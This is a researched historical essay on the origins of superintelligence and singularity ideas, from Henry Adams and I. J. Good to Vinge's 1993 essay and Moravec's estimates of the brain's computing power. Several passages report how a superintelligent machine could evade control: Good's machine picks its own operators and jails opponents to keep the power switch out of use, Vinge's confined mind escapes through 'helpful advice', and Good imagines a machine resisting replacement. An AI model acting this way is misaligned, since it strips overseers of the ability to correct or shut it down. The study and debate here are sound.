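# Historical origins of concern about superintelligence and runaway technological growth

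## What do "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean, and what had been said of them before 1980?

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The technological singularity, in one common sense, is the moment when greater-than-human intelligence appears and older ways of forecasting human affairs stop working. Both ideas belong to a debate that took shape from the early 1980s, when a few scientists, novelists and transhumanist writers argued that technology was accelerating towards machines far more intelligent than people. They disagreed about when this would happen, how fast the world would then change, whether it was dangerous, and whether to hurry, steer or stop it.

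Many of the ideas they debated were already decades old. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a curve of accelerating progress. Between 1951 and 1970, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had worked together on wartime codebreaking in Britain, described how thinking machines might outgrow human control.

### The vocabulary

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests a scale for what "far exceeds" means. It starts with a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and moves up to one more intelligent than any person. Superintelligence is well above both, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The range of abilities also matters. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence, though one that could also run a laboratory and negotiate a treaty better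 than anyone alive would be a candidate.

"Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Writers on technology use the word more loosely. Chalmers records meanings that range from any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results to speed and intelligence literally going to infinity. He reserves the word for a process in which intelligent machines build still more intelligent ones, while Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), treats the arrival of superhuman intelligence as essential.

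Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the word seems to go back to the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley proposed it in a 1957 book as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, not just through exceptional individuals. For example, a drug that gives a healthy student a better memory than anyone has ever had is a transhumanist project, while one that restores an old man's failing memory is ordinary medicine.

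One of the more extreme projects is uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer by simulating the brain in detail. Bostrom describes three steps. Technicians first scan a brain, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into automated microscopes. They then use the scans to reconstruct the network of neurons, and combine it with computer models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they run the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, the person scanned might wake up as software with their memories intact. Transhumanists disagree about whether that person would have survived or only left a copy.

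Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, which amounts to roughly a thousandfold increase in twenty years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed the exponential trend in 1965. People often stretch the law to cover the speed or cost of computing. The industry kept the doubling going by devoting vastly more labour and money to it, though some people treat the trend as a law of nature. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic review which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

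### Accelerating progress: Adams and von Neumann

The older source of these ideas had nothing to do with computers. Henry Adams, a great-grandson of the second American president, generalised from the rate at which coal extraction doubled to what he called a law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Adams then extended the law to thought itself, which he believed advanced as regularly as a body in motion. By 1909 he expected the curve of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. That year has passed, and the method had visible weaknesses from the start, since coal output measures energy, not ideas, and a quantity that keeps doubling is still finite on any given date.

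Half a century later, the word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), commemorates his friend, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had helped lay the foundations of electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

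This sentence closes a paragraph about mathematics, a setting that is easy to miss because later writers have so often quoted it next to predictions about artificial intelligence. Von Neumann feared that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and Ulam quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The remark about a singularity follows directly. Ulam puts the worry about science in quotation marks but not the singularity, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. He also gives no date for the conversation. The sentence concerns technology and "the mode of human life", and does not mention machines that think or design other machines.

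Von Neumann's own published writing is consistent with this. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reproduces an essay he wrote for *Fortune* magazine in 1955, which describes a rapidly maturing crisis. His argument was about geography and politics. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, he wrote, industry could keep growing safely because it had ever more territory to grow into. That room had now run out, leaving a world too small and too poorly organised for its own technology.

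Von Neumann separately discussed machines that build machines, in lectures of 1948 and 1949. He observed that an automaton that makes other automata will normally make simpler ones, just as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. He argued that this need not hold above some critical level of complexity. An automaton could then copy itself, or produce something more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments that Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2012, treats the 1949 lecture as very nearly a statement of the intelligence explosion. That is a fair reading, although von Neumann described growth in complexity and potential, and did not say explicitly that the machines would be cleverer than people. Ulam's report of the conversation does not connect the two lines of thought.

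### Machines that take control: Turing

The fear that machines might rule is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, partly in jest, predicted that machines would become the dominant power on the planet and called for them all to be destroyed. Turing, who knew Butler's work, later discussed the idea seriously on the radio.

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 broadcast in which Turing reasoned that a machine able to think might think better than people do. He considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but this did not much comfort him, because even if it worked, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing did not think the matter urgent. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes his view that the prospect was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next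 thousand years.

Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He expected machines to reach this point by learning from experience. Good later added the idea of machines redesigning machines.

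### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician, developed the idea over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could be set to design a better one. This would set off an "explosion", and people could hand over all the problems of science to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

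In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to the level of a human baby would mostly take money, and reaching the level of a baby Newton would take a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good also considered that the machine might be selfish and not want to be replaced by its successor. In that case, he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

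The version that everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its central passage is only a few lines long, and the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
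4. Those machines could design better ones in turn. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are close to being true by definition, if such a machine can exist. The argument depends mainly on step 4. People built the first machine, so a machine that designs better than people can presumably improve on itself once. An explosion requires repeated improvements that do not dwindle towards zero. The missing premise is what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent improvement led only to a 5 per cent improvement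 in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the improvements would never stop, but intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it began.

Good gave no evidence for this premise in the famous passage, though he had been more open about the doubts in 1962. He conceded then that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as firms and countries can grow too large. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Sixty years later, Thorstad made the related objection that easy discoveries run out first and each new one takes more effort than the last.

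Vinge quotes Good's sentence for step 5 in full, but Chalmers and Bostrom both end it at "ever make" and omit the proviso, which turns a conditional statement into something like a promise. The condition is also demanding. Good identified the problem of control but did not solve it, because he relied on the machine itself to explain how to control it, and a machine that people could trust to answer honestly would already be largely under control.

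Good opened the same article by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a good guess given the artificial neural networks behind today's AI systems. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

### Two ideas under one word

Histories of the singularity regularly include both Adams and Good, but they made different claims. Adams wrote about accelerating change, a trend that can continue even if no machine ever thinks. The evidence for such a trend is a long series of measurements, of coal or transistors, for example. Good described an intelligence explosion, a mechanism that could begin even after a century of stagnation if somebody built a machine good enough at designing machines.

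Different evidence would also count against each claim. The end of Moore's law would weaken a forecast based on extrapolated curves, but it would at most delay the explosion Good described. Evidence that design gets harder faster than designers get cleverer would refute Good's argument but not Adams's forecast, because his curve never depended on machines designing anything.

Linking runaway technological growth to superintelligence is reasonable as a hypothesis about the future, but wrong as a description of what was said in the 1950s. Faster chips may bring the first intelligent machine nearer, and that machine might then design faster chips. Ulam's sentence sounds like a prophecy about computers because von Neumann was known as a computer pioneer. Bostrom reads it as a seeming allusion to the singularity hypothesis, then turns to Good for the first clear statement.

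### Warnings without a movement

By 1970 most of the case for concern had been published. In 1966 a writer named Cade had added a political argument, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, that any major nation led by a superior machine would rise to dominate the others. Cade concluded that some nation would sooner or later build one, and the rest would have to follow or submit. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, told much the same story.

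Good returned to control in 1970, in an essay that *AI Risk & Opportunity* also quotes. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and then locked up. He wrote that people would do better to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980 and proposed that someone start an association for the purpose.

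No such association seems to have appeared by his deadline. Chalmers writes that the 1965 article went largely unappreciated at the time, and suspects that the speculative flavour of the subject put academics off. But in 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated its opening line about human survival, along with the alternative that the machine might make the human race redundant. The warnings were scattered across a radio programme, a corporate research report, an anthology of scientific speculation and a few novels, and most were asides by people who mainly worked on other things.

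The timing did not help either. Good recalled that when Turing first wrote about thinking machines, most scientists denied that anyone could build them. Turing's horizon of a thousand years gave nobody a reason to hurry, and Good's date of 1978 passed without anything resembling an ultraintelligent machine. The people most inclined to take such prospects seriously were busy with other causes. Bostrom describes the groups that formed in the 1970s and 1980s around life extension, space colonisation and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. These groups were often isolated from one another, and whatever views they shared did not yet form a common outlook.

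## What did Vernor Vinge predict, and why did he think it could not be prevented?

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave these scattered warnings a name and a wide audience. In 1993 he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also argued that if this was possible at all, nobody could prevent it.

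### A novelist's problem

The idea began with a plot problem. Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with computer-enhanced intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. *Vinge's Law*, a page on the difficulty of inventing such characters, reproduces his account of sending something similar to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, who replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't know exactly what a far cleverer character would think without being just as clever.

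Vinge told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, that he first used the word "singularity" for this barrier in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he met there, agreed with everything except the word. In a 2008 interview printed in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled Moravec objecting that the change would be smooth and quite intelligible to anyone taking part in it, and saying that he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge conceded in the same interview that his claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

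Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives the key passage as its earliest example of the word in this sense. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He believed the prospect already haunted science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, they needed "a nuclear war in between" to hold technology back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

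This is an odd sort of evidence, but it has some value because writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will do. If many of them get stuck at the same place, that shows a limit on their imagination, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can build the machines.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is set after most of humanity has disappeared. Reactor, a science-fiction magazine, describes the plot as concerning the people who missed whatever happened. They were inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stands still. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he invented a galaxy whose physics limits intelligence in some regions, which allowed him to include characters with human-level intelligence.

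### The 1993 essay

Vinge made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium at NASA's Lewis Research Center in March 1993. According to *Vision 21* (1993), NASA's record of the event, the organisers wanted to encourage thinking about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge predicted that humans would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after.

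He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that was "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might together become superhumanly intelligent. People might become so closely connected to computers that they could be considered superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

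Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. But he noted that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and in comments written in 2003 he added that the fourth did too, indirectly. Those comments appear in *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the essay. The four routes therefore give less assurance than four independent ones would, because a long stall in computing would delay all of them.

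To explain why progress would then speed up, Vinge compared human thought with evolution. When a climate turns cold, a species grows thicker fur only over many generations, as the animals with thin fur die young. A person can imagine the coming winter and sew a coat. In Vinge's terms, the world acts as its own simulator in natural selection, while people run the "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. They could also create even more intelligent minds in even less time.

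Vinge's comparison supplies a mechanism that Good's few lines lacked, but a simulation helps only to the extent that it matches the world. If nobody understands a disease well enough to model it, researchers have to give a drug to patients and wait for the results, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait. The economist Robin Hanson collected some other writers' objections in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998).

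Vinge thought the closest precedent for the singularity was the rise of humankind among the animals. He liked to illustrate this with Mark Twain and a goldfish, as he did in an interview that *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, by More, reproduces. If Twain were brought forward to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same tour would stay "permanently clueless". People can understand the results of ordinary progress, as Twain could, but they would understand the world after the singularity no better than the goldfish understood 1997.

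Taken literally, that would rule out any statement about the world afterwards, including the many that Vinge made. *Vinge's Law* also sets out a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that people may be able to predict that a superior mind will achieve its goals without being able to predict how. For example, nobody can predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless they can play as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will probably win.

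### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. One, "weak superhumanity", is a mind like a human one that runs faster. In his example, a mind running at a million times human speed would live through about 2,700 years in a day. He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after experiencing tens of thousands of years.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a better kind of mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running enormously fast and asked whether even a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it any human insight. The dog would never understand a contract or a proof, however much time it had. Similarly, a strongly superhuman mind might have thoughts that no person could reach in any amount of time.

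Vinge added that a dog's mind might produce something different if someone cleverly rewired it first. This exception matters for people because, unlike dogs, they can study how minds work. A weakly superhuman mind with thousands of years to study minds might learn how to become a strongly superhuman one.

Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was about minds that were merely fast. He believed that anyone guessing about the world after the singularity should think about strong superintelligence instead.

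### Why a ban would fail

Vinge's argument that the singularity could not be prevented takes up only a paragraph. Its steps, with the fourth one made explicit, are these:

1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so compelling that somebody will pursue it, whatever laws or customs forbid.
3. A ban therefore only ensures that someone else gets the advance first.
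4. Greater-than-human intelligence lies at the end of a series of such advances.
5. So if people can create it, they will.

Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". But in the interview that More reproduces, he said that he did not regard the singularity as a certainty, only as one of the more plausible scenarios. He was more certain that countries that passed bans and people who abstained would be the losers.

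The third step is plausible for a country that acts alone. But if every country joined a ban and could check that the others were complying, there would be no "someone else" to take the lead. The argument therefore assumes that no such agreement can be enforced, and Vinge did not defend the assumption. His only example of a ban was the fictional law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against machines that imitate the human mind.

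There is historical evidence both for and against Vinge's view. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them, as Vinge would have expected. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, so states sometimes give up even an advantage they already hold. But one determined cheat is enough for Vinge's conclusion to hold, so his argument depends mainly on how easily others could catch it.

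How easily the work could be policed depends on the technology. Much of the work Vinge had in mind in 1993 took place on ordinary workstations and office networks, and he observed that many of the people doing it did not recognise that it could lead to superhuman intelligence. No inspector could have distinguished it from the rest of the computer industry's work. Research that needed rare and enormous machines would be much easier to police.

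Another claim in the same essay creates a problem for the first step. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of the ultraintelligent machine, which was that it would not be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, the nation that built it first would gain no lasting advantage. Each earlier advance would be worth having but the last would not, so two rival governments that both believed this would have a reason to stop before it together.

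Vinge did not address this directly, but his account suggests a reply. He expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". If nobody can tell which advance is the last safe one, each side will be tempted to make one more. This is a strong reply, but it depends on nobody knowing where the danger begins, which is also a reason to stop early if stopping is possible.

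Vinge also thought that trying to suppress a technology would make it more dangerous. He told Orban that suppression usually confines the work to elites or the military and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts. He preferred to rely on the many well-educated people of goodwill whom the internet had connected. His argument counts against secrecy as much as against bans, since a government can restrict a technology and still discuss it in public.

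### Locked rooms and built-in rules

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his proposals for molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with machines that place individual molecules), was more hopeful than Vinge that people could control superhumanly intelligent machines. Vinge reports that Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence in the near future and saw it as a threat. But Drexler argued that people could confine such machines, physically or by rules, examine their results, and use them safely.

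Vinge considered physically confining a superintelligence "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their house, able to send only limited messages to masters who thought a million times more slowly. Several years of planning for the prisoner would be a few minutes for the masters. He argued that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that also happened to bring about an escape.

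The machine's advantage in the story is speed, which its keepers could remove by halting it between questions. But it might also think better than they do. The deeper difficulty is that people build the machine to use its answers. If it gave no answers, it would be safe but worthless, and any advice that people act on gives it some influence over the outside world. Drexler's hope is most reasonable when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof, and least reasonable when nobody can judge the effects of advice until they have followed it.

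The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version. He still found the idea attractive, and pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over.

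This second objection repeats the argument from competition. If governments could enforce an agreement to build only the safer machines, their lower ability would be a drawback but would not rule them out. Vinge also offered no evidence that making machines safe must reduce their ability so much. People may prefer a machine they can trust to one that is slightly cleverer.

### How bad it could be

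Vinge thought the era after humanity could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening. He suggested considering how people treat animals. A superhuman civilisation might still have many uses for minds of about human ability, as components of devices or of larger minds, and these might be the nearest thing left to humanity. Some might only process signals, while others might seem very human but have a single-minded devotion to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital.

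Vinge could answer this only with a principle he remembered from Good, though he could not find the source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." If people followed it, they would have some reason to hope that greater minds might follow it too. He admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is hard to say what the superior party would gain.

Even the best outcome, in which people became their own successors and never died, troubled Vinge. He thought a mind that stayed the same size would repeat itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had once been. Such minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge concluded that ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging selves would not fit the new era.

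In his 2003 comments, Vinge paid more attention to how fast the transition might happen. He contrasted a "soft takeoff", lasting decades or longer, with a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours. He thought a soft takeoff would leave time for planning and experiment. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two nations. The last hours might contain the equivalent of decades of espionage, and people would surrender all control to some very destructive goal.

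But Vinge was not convinced that machines would exterminate people. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave, reports his reasoning that the machines would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. He answered "about four hours" when his host asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

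### Amplifying people instead

Vinge thought people could not prevent what he predicted, but might influence how it happened, because they would start it. He compared it to an avalanche, which starts with something small however large it becomes. He was most interested in intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate artificial mind.

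Vinge gave two reasons for thinking that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building pure AI. First, it could build on the human brain, where the hardest problems of development were already solved. Second, it was already under way, because every improvement in people's access to information adds to their natural intelligence. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

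Vinge's proposals were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, an idea he later found in Good's 1965 paper. He wanted software that would help a committee think better than its individual members, and a way for people to reach the network without sitting at a desk, which smartphones have since provided. He also wrote about direct links to the brain as a more distant possibility, noting that even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. He expected the internet to progress fastest of all, and thought it might bring about the singularity first.

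Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building an intelligent machine, but he admitted that he could not. Amplifying a few individuals would create what one of his early readers called a rather sinister elite. People also have aggressive tendencies that evolved over millions of years, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

Vinge returned to the problem in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He accepted the danger of what a friend called "bloody baggage" and suggested two ways to reduce it. Governments could not ban secret military research on amplification, but they could encourage public research, and as many people as possible should share the benefits. He gave a better reason for preferring this route, which was that amplified researchers might be able to keep up as events approached the runaway.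 That might not slow the transition, but somebody would still understand it well enough to exercise some control.

Vinge's own argument about competition could undermine his plan to amplify human intelligence. If artificial minds improve faster than enhanced people, rivals will build artificial minds. The plan therefore depends on his guess that amplification is the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence. So far AI has advanced much further than brain implants, which counts against the guess, although a scientist who works with an AI system is also an amplified human in his sense.

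### How to tell that it is not coming

Vinge described what would count as evidence for or against his prediction. As the singularity approached, he expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever more quickly. In 1995 he told Kelly, in *Singular Visionary*, that if he was right, the singularity would happen within fifty years. If he was wrong, fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it could not happen.

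In 1993 Vinge wrote that if his prediction was going to fail, computer hardware would level off early in the new century. He described a workshop the year before where researchers had disagreed about how far the largest computers fell short of the brain. Some put the gap at a factor of a thousand or less. Others thought that single neurons might be much more powerful than most people believed, in which case the gap could be a factor of ten billion. At the pace of Moore's law, closing the smaller gap would take about twenty years and closing the larger one about sixty-six. If the larger figure was right, Vinge thought, chips might become too complicated to design before they were powerful enough to help design them, and progress would stop.

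By 2003 he believed this had missed the strongest objection, which was about software. People might build computers as powerful as the brain and never learn how to organise them into a mind. He proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, a computer a million times more powerful than an early model would do only twice as well as one a thousand times more powerful. Hardware that doubled in power every two years would bring the same small gain each decade, so growth would not run away.

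He therefore advised people to watch whether large software projects succeeded and whether anyone could use ideas from biology to teach or grow a machine instead of writing out its instructions. Developers have since got around much of the obstacle by building AI systems that learn from examples, using networks loosely modelled on the brain.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the notes for Vinge's San Francisco talk, gives the fullest account of a future without the singularity. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he imagined a future in which nobody ever managed to "do the software". Large projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would stop paying for faster chips that they could not use, and manufacturers would slow down despite facing no physical limit. Vinge called this the Age of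 Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

He sketched three futures that might follow:

- **A Return to MADness.** Environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and one "bad afternoon" brings civilisation down.
- **The Golden Age.** Population falls peacefully, living standards rise everywhere, and education and communication make people wiser. Vinge wanted research into longer lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to plan for them.
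- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters and recoveries follow one another for thousands of years, and archaeologists who can recover lost software become the most useful people alive.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He thought nuclear weapons and environmental threats would still endanger people if the machines never came. As a remedy, he proposed self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, and he urged his audience to reject any major programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to make reaching orbit at least ten times cheaper.

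## How did Moravec and Kurzweil date the arrival of human-level machines, and how have the dates held up?

Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 on only rough arithmetic. Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who had objected to the word "singularity", and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software, tried to calculate the date. Both estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in how much computing a fixed sum of money buys to find the year in which that sum would buy computing power equal to the brain's.

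The wait in years is T × log₂(B ÷ C), where B is the brain's speed, C is the speed of the computer that the money buys today, and T is the number of years computer speed takes to double. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec thought a typical personal computer would have to become at least a million times more powerful to match the brain. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which take 20 years if speed doubles every year and 40 years if it doubles every two. Moravec allowed 30 or 40 years, although he reported that computer speed had been doubling every year in the 1990s.

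### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began to worry about computing power in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe could not do even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimating that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second, a million times what AI researchers then had. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years, but nobody mounted one.

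For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job he already knew how to program. He chose the retina, which detects edges and movement before passing its results to the brain. The later and fuller version of the calculation comes from *Rise of the Robots* and from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*:

1. The retina watches about a million small patches of the image and checks each one about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
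2. An efficient robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection.
3. The retina therefore does work worth a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000.
5. The whole brain therefore does work worth 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

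In 1988, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, and got 10 trillion calculations per second. He later scaled by volume or mass instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

The method doesn't require simulating neurons, because it estimates only how much computing would do the same job. Its weakness is that the estimate depends entirely on the retina, an unusual piece of tissue. Moravec admitted this and could not say whether it made his estimate too high or too low. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution might have packed more computation into it than into other tissue, or the constraint might have made it less efficient than the rest of the brain.

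Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, calculated chess moves at a rate equivalent to 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, so he took the close match as support for the estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his calculation from the retina had given a figure ten times as high for the brain, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible. About a dozen years later, programs on mobile phones played at grandmaster strength while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue, so the computing power that chess requires also depends on how good the software is.

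Moravec based his date on when the required computing speed would become affordable. He reasoned that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what any person could do, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Some engineers predicted that chips would soon stop improving, but he pointed out that others had made similar predictions in the mid-1970s, just before progress sped up.

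### What a wrong estimate costs

Moravec also attributed AI's disappointing progress to slow hardware. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computer prices fell. After 1990, their machines sped up to 500 MIPS in eight years, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars.

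Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether it would then make sense to fire most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the sites would have increased their power a hundredfold, "about a seven year advantage", but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. The seven-year figure follows from computing power doubling every year. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which take 6.6 years at that rate, 10 years at one every eighteen months, and 13 years at one every two years.

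A mistake about the brain's computing power shifts the date by the same amount. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who took part in the same commentary, preferred to scale by neurons. He concluded that Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too small, although his own count of neurons implied that it was too large. In a separate calculation, he estimated that the small columns of cells that make up the cortex have 100 trillion links between them, each carrying about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

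So two people whose estimates of the brain's computing power differ a hundredfold could still agree on the date to within about a decade. The method is far more sensitive to the doubling time. If computers double in speed every two years instead of every year, the wait doubles, and if they stop improving too early, they never reach human level.

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used an even wider range of estimates for the brain's computing power. His lower figure was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the upper one, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom expected the best machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024,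 depending on whether speed doubled every twelve months or every eighteen. He thought AI researchers might have to wait another ten years for access to such machines.

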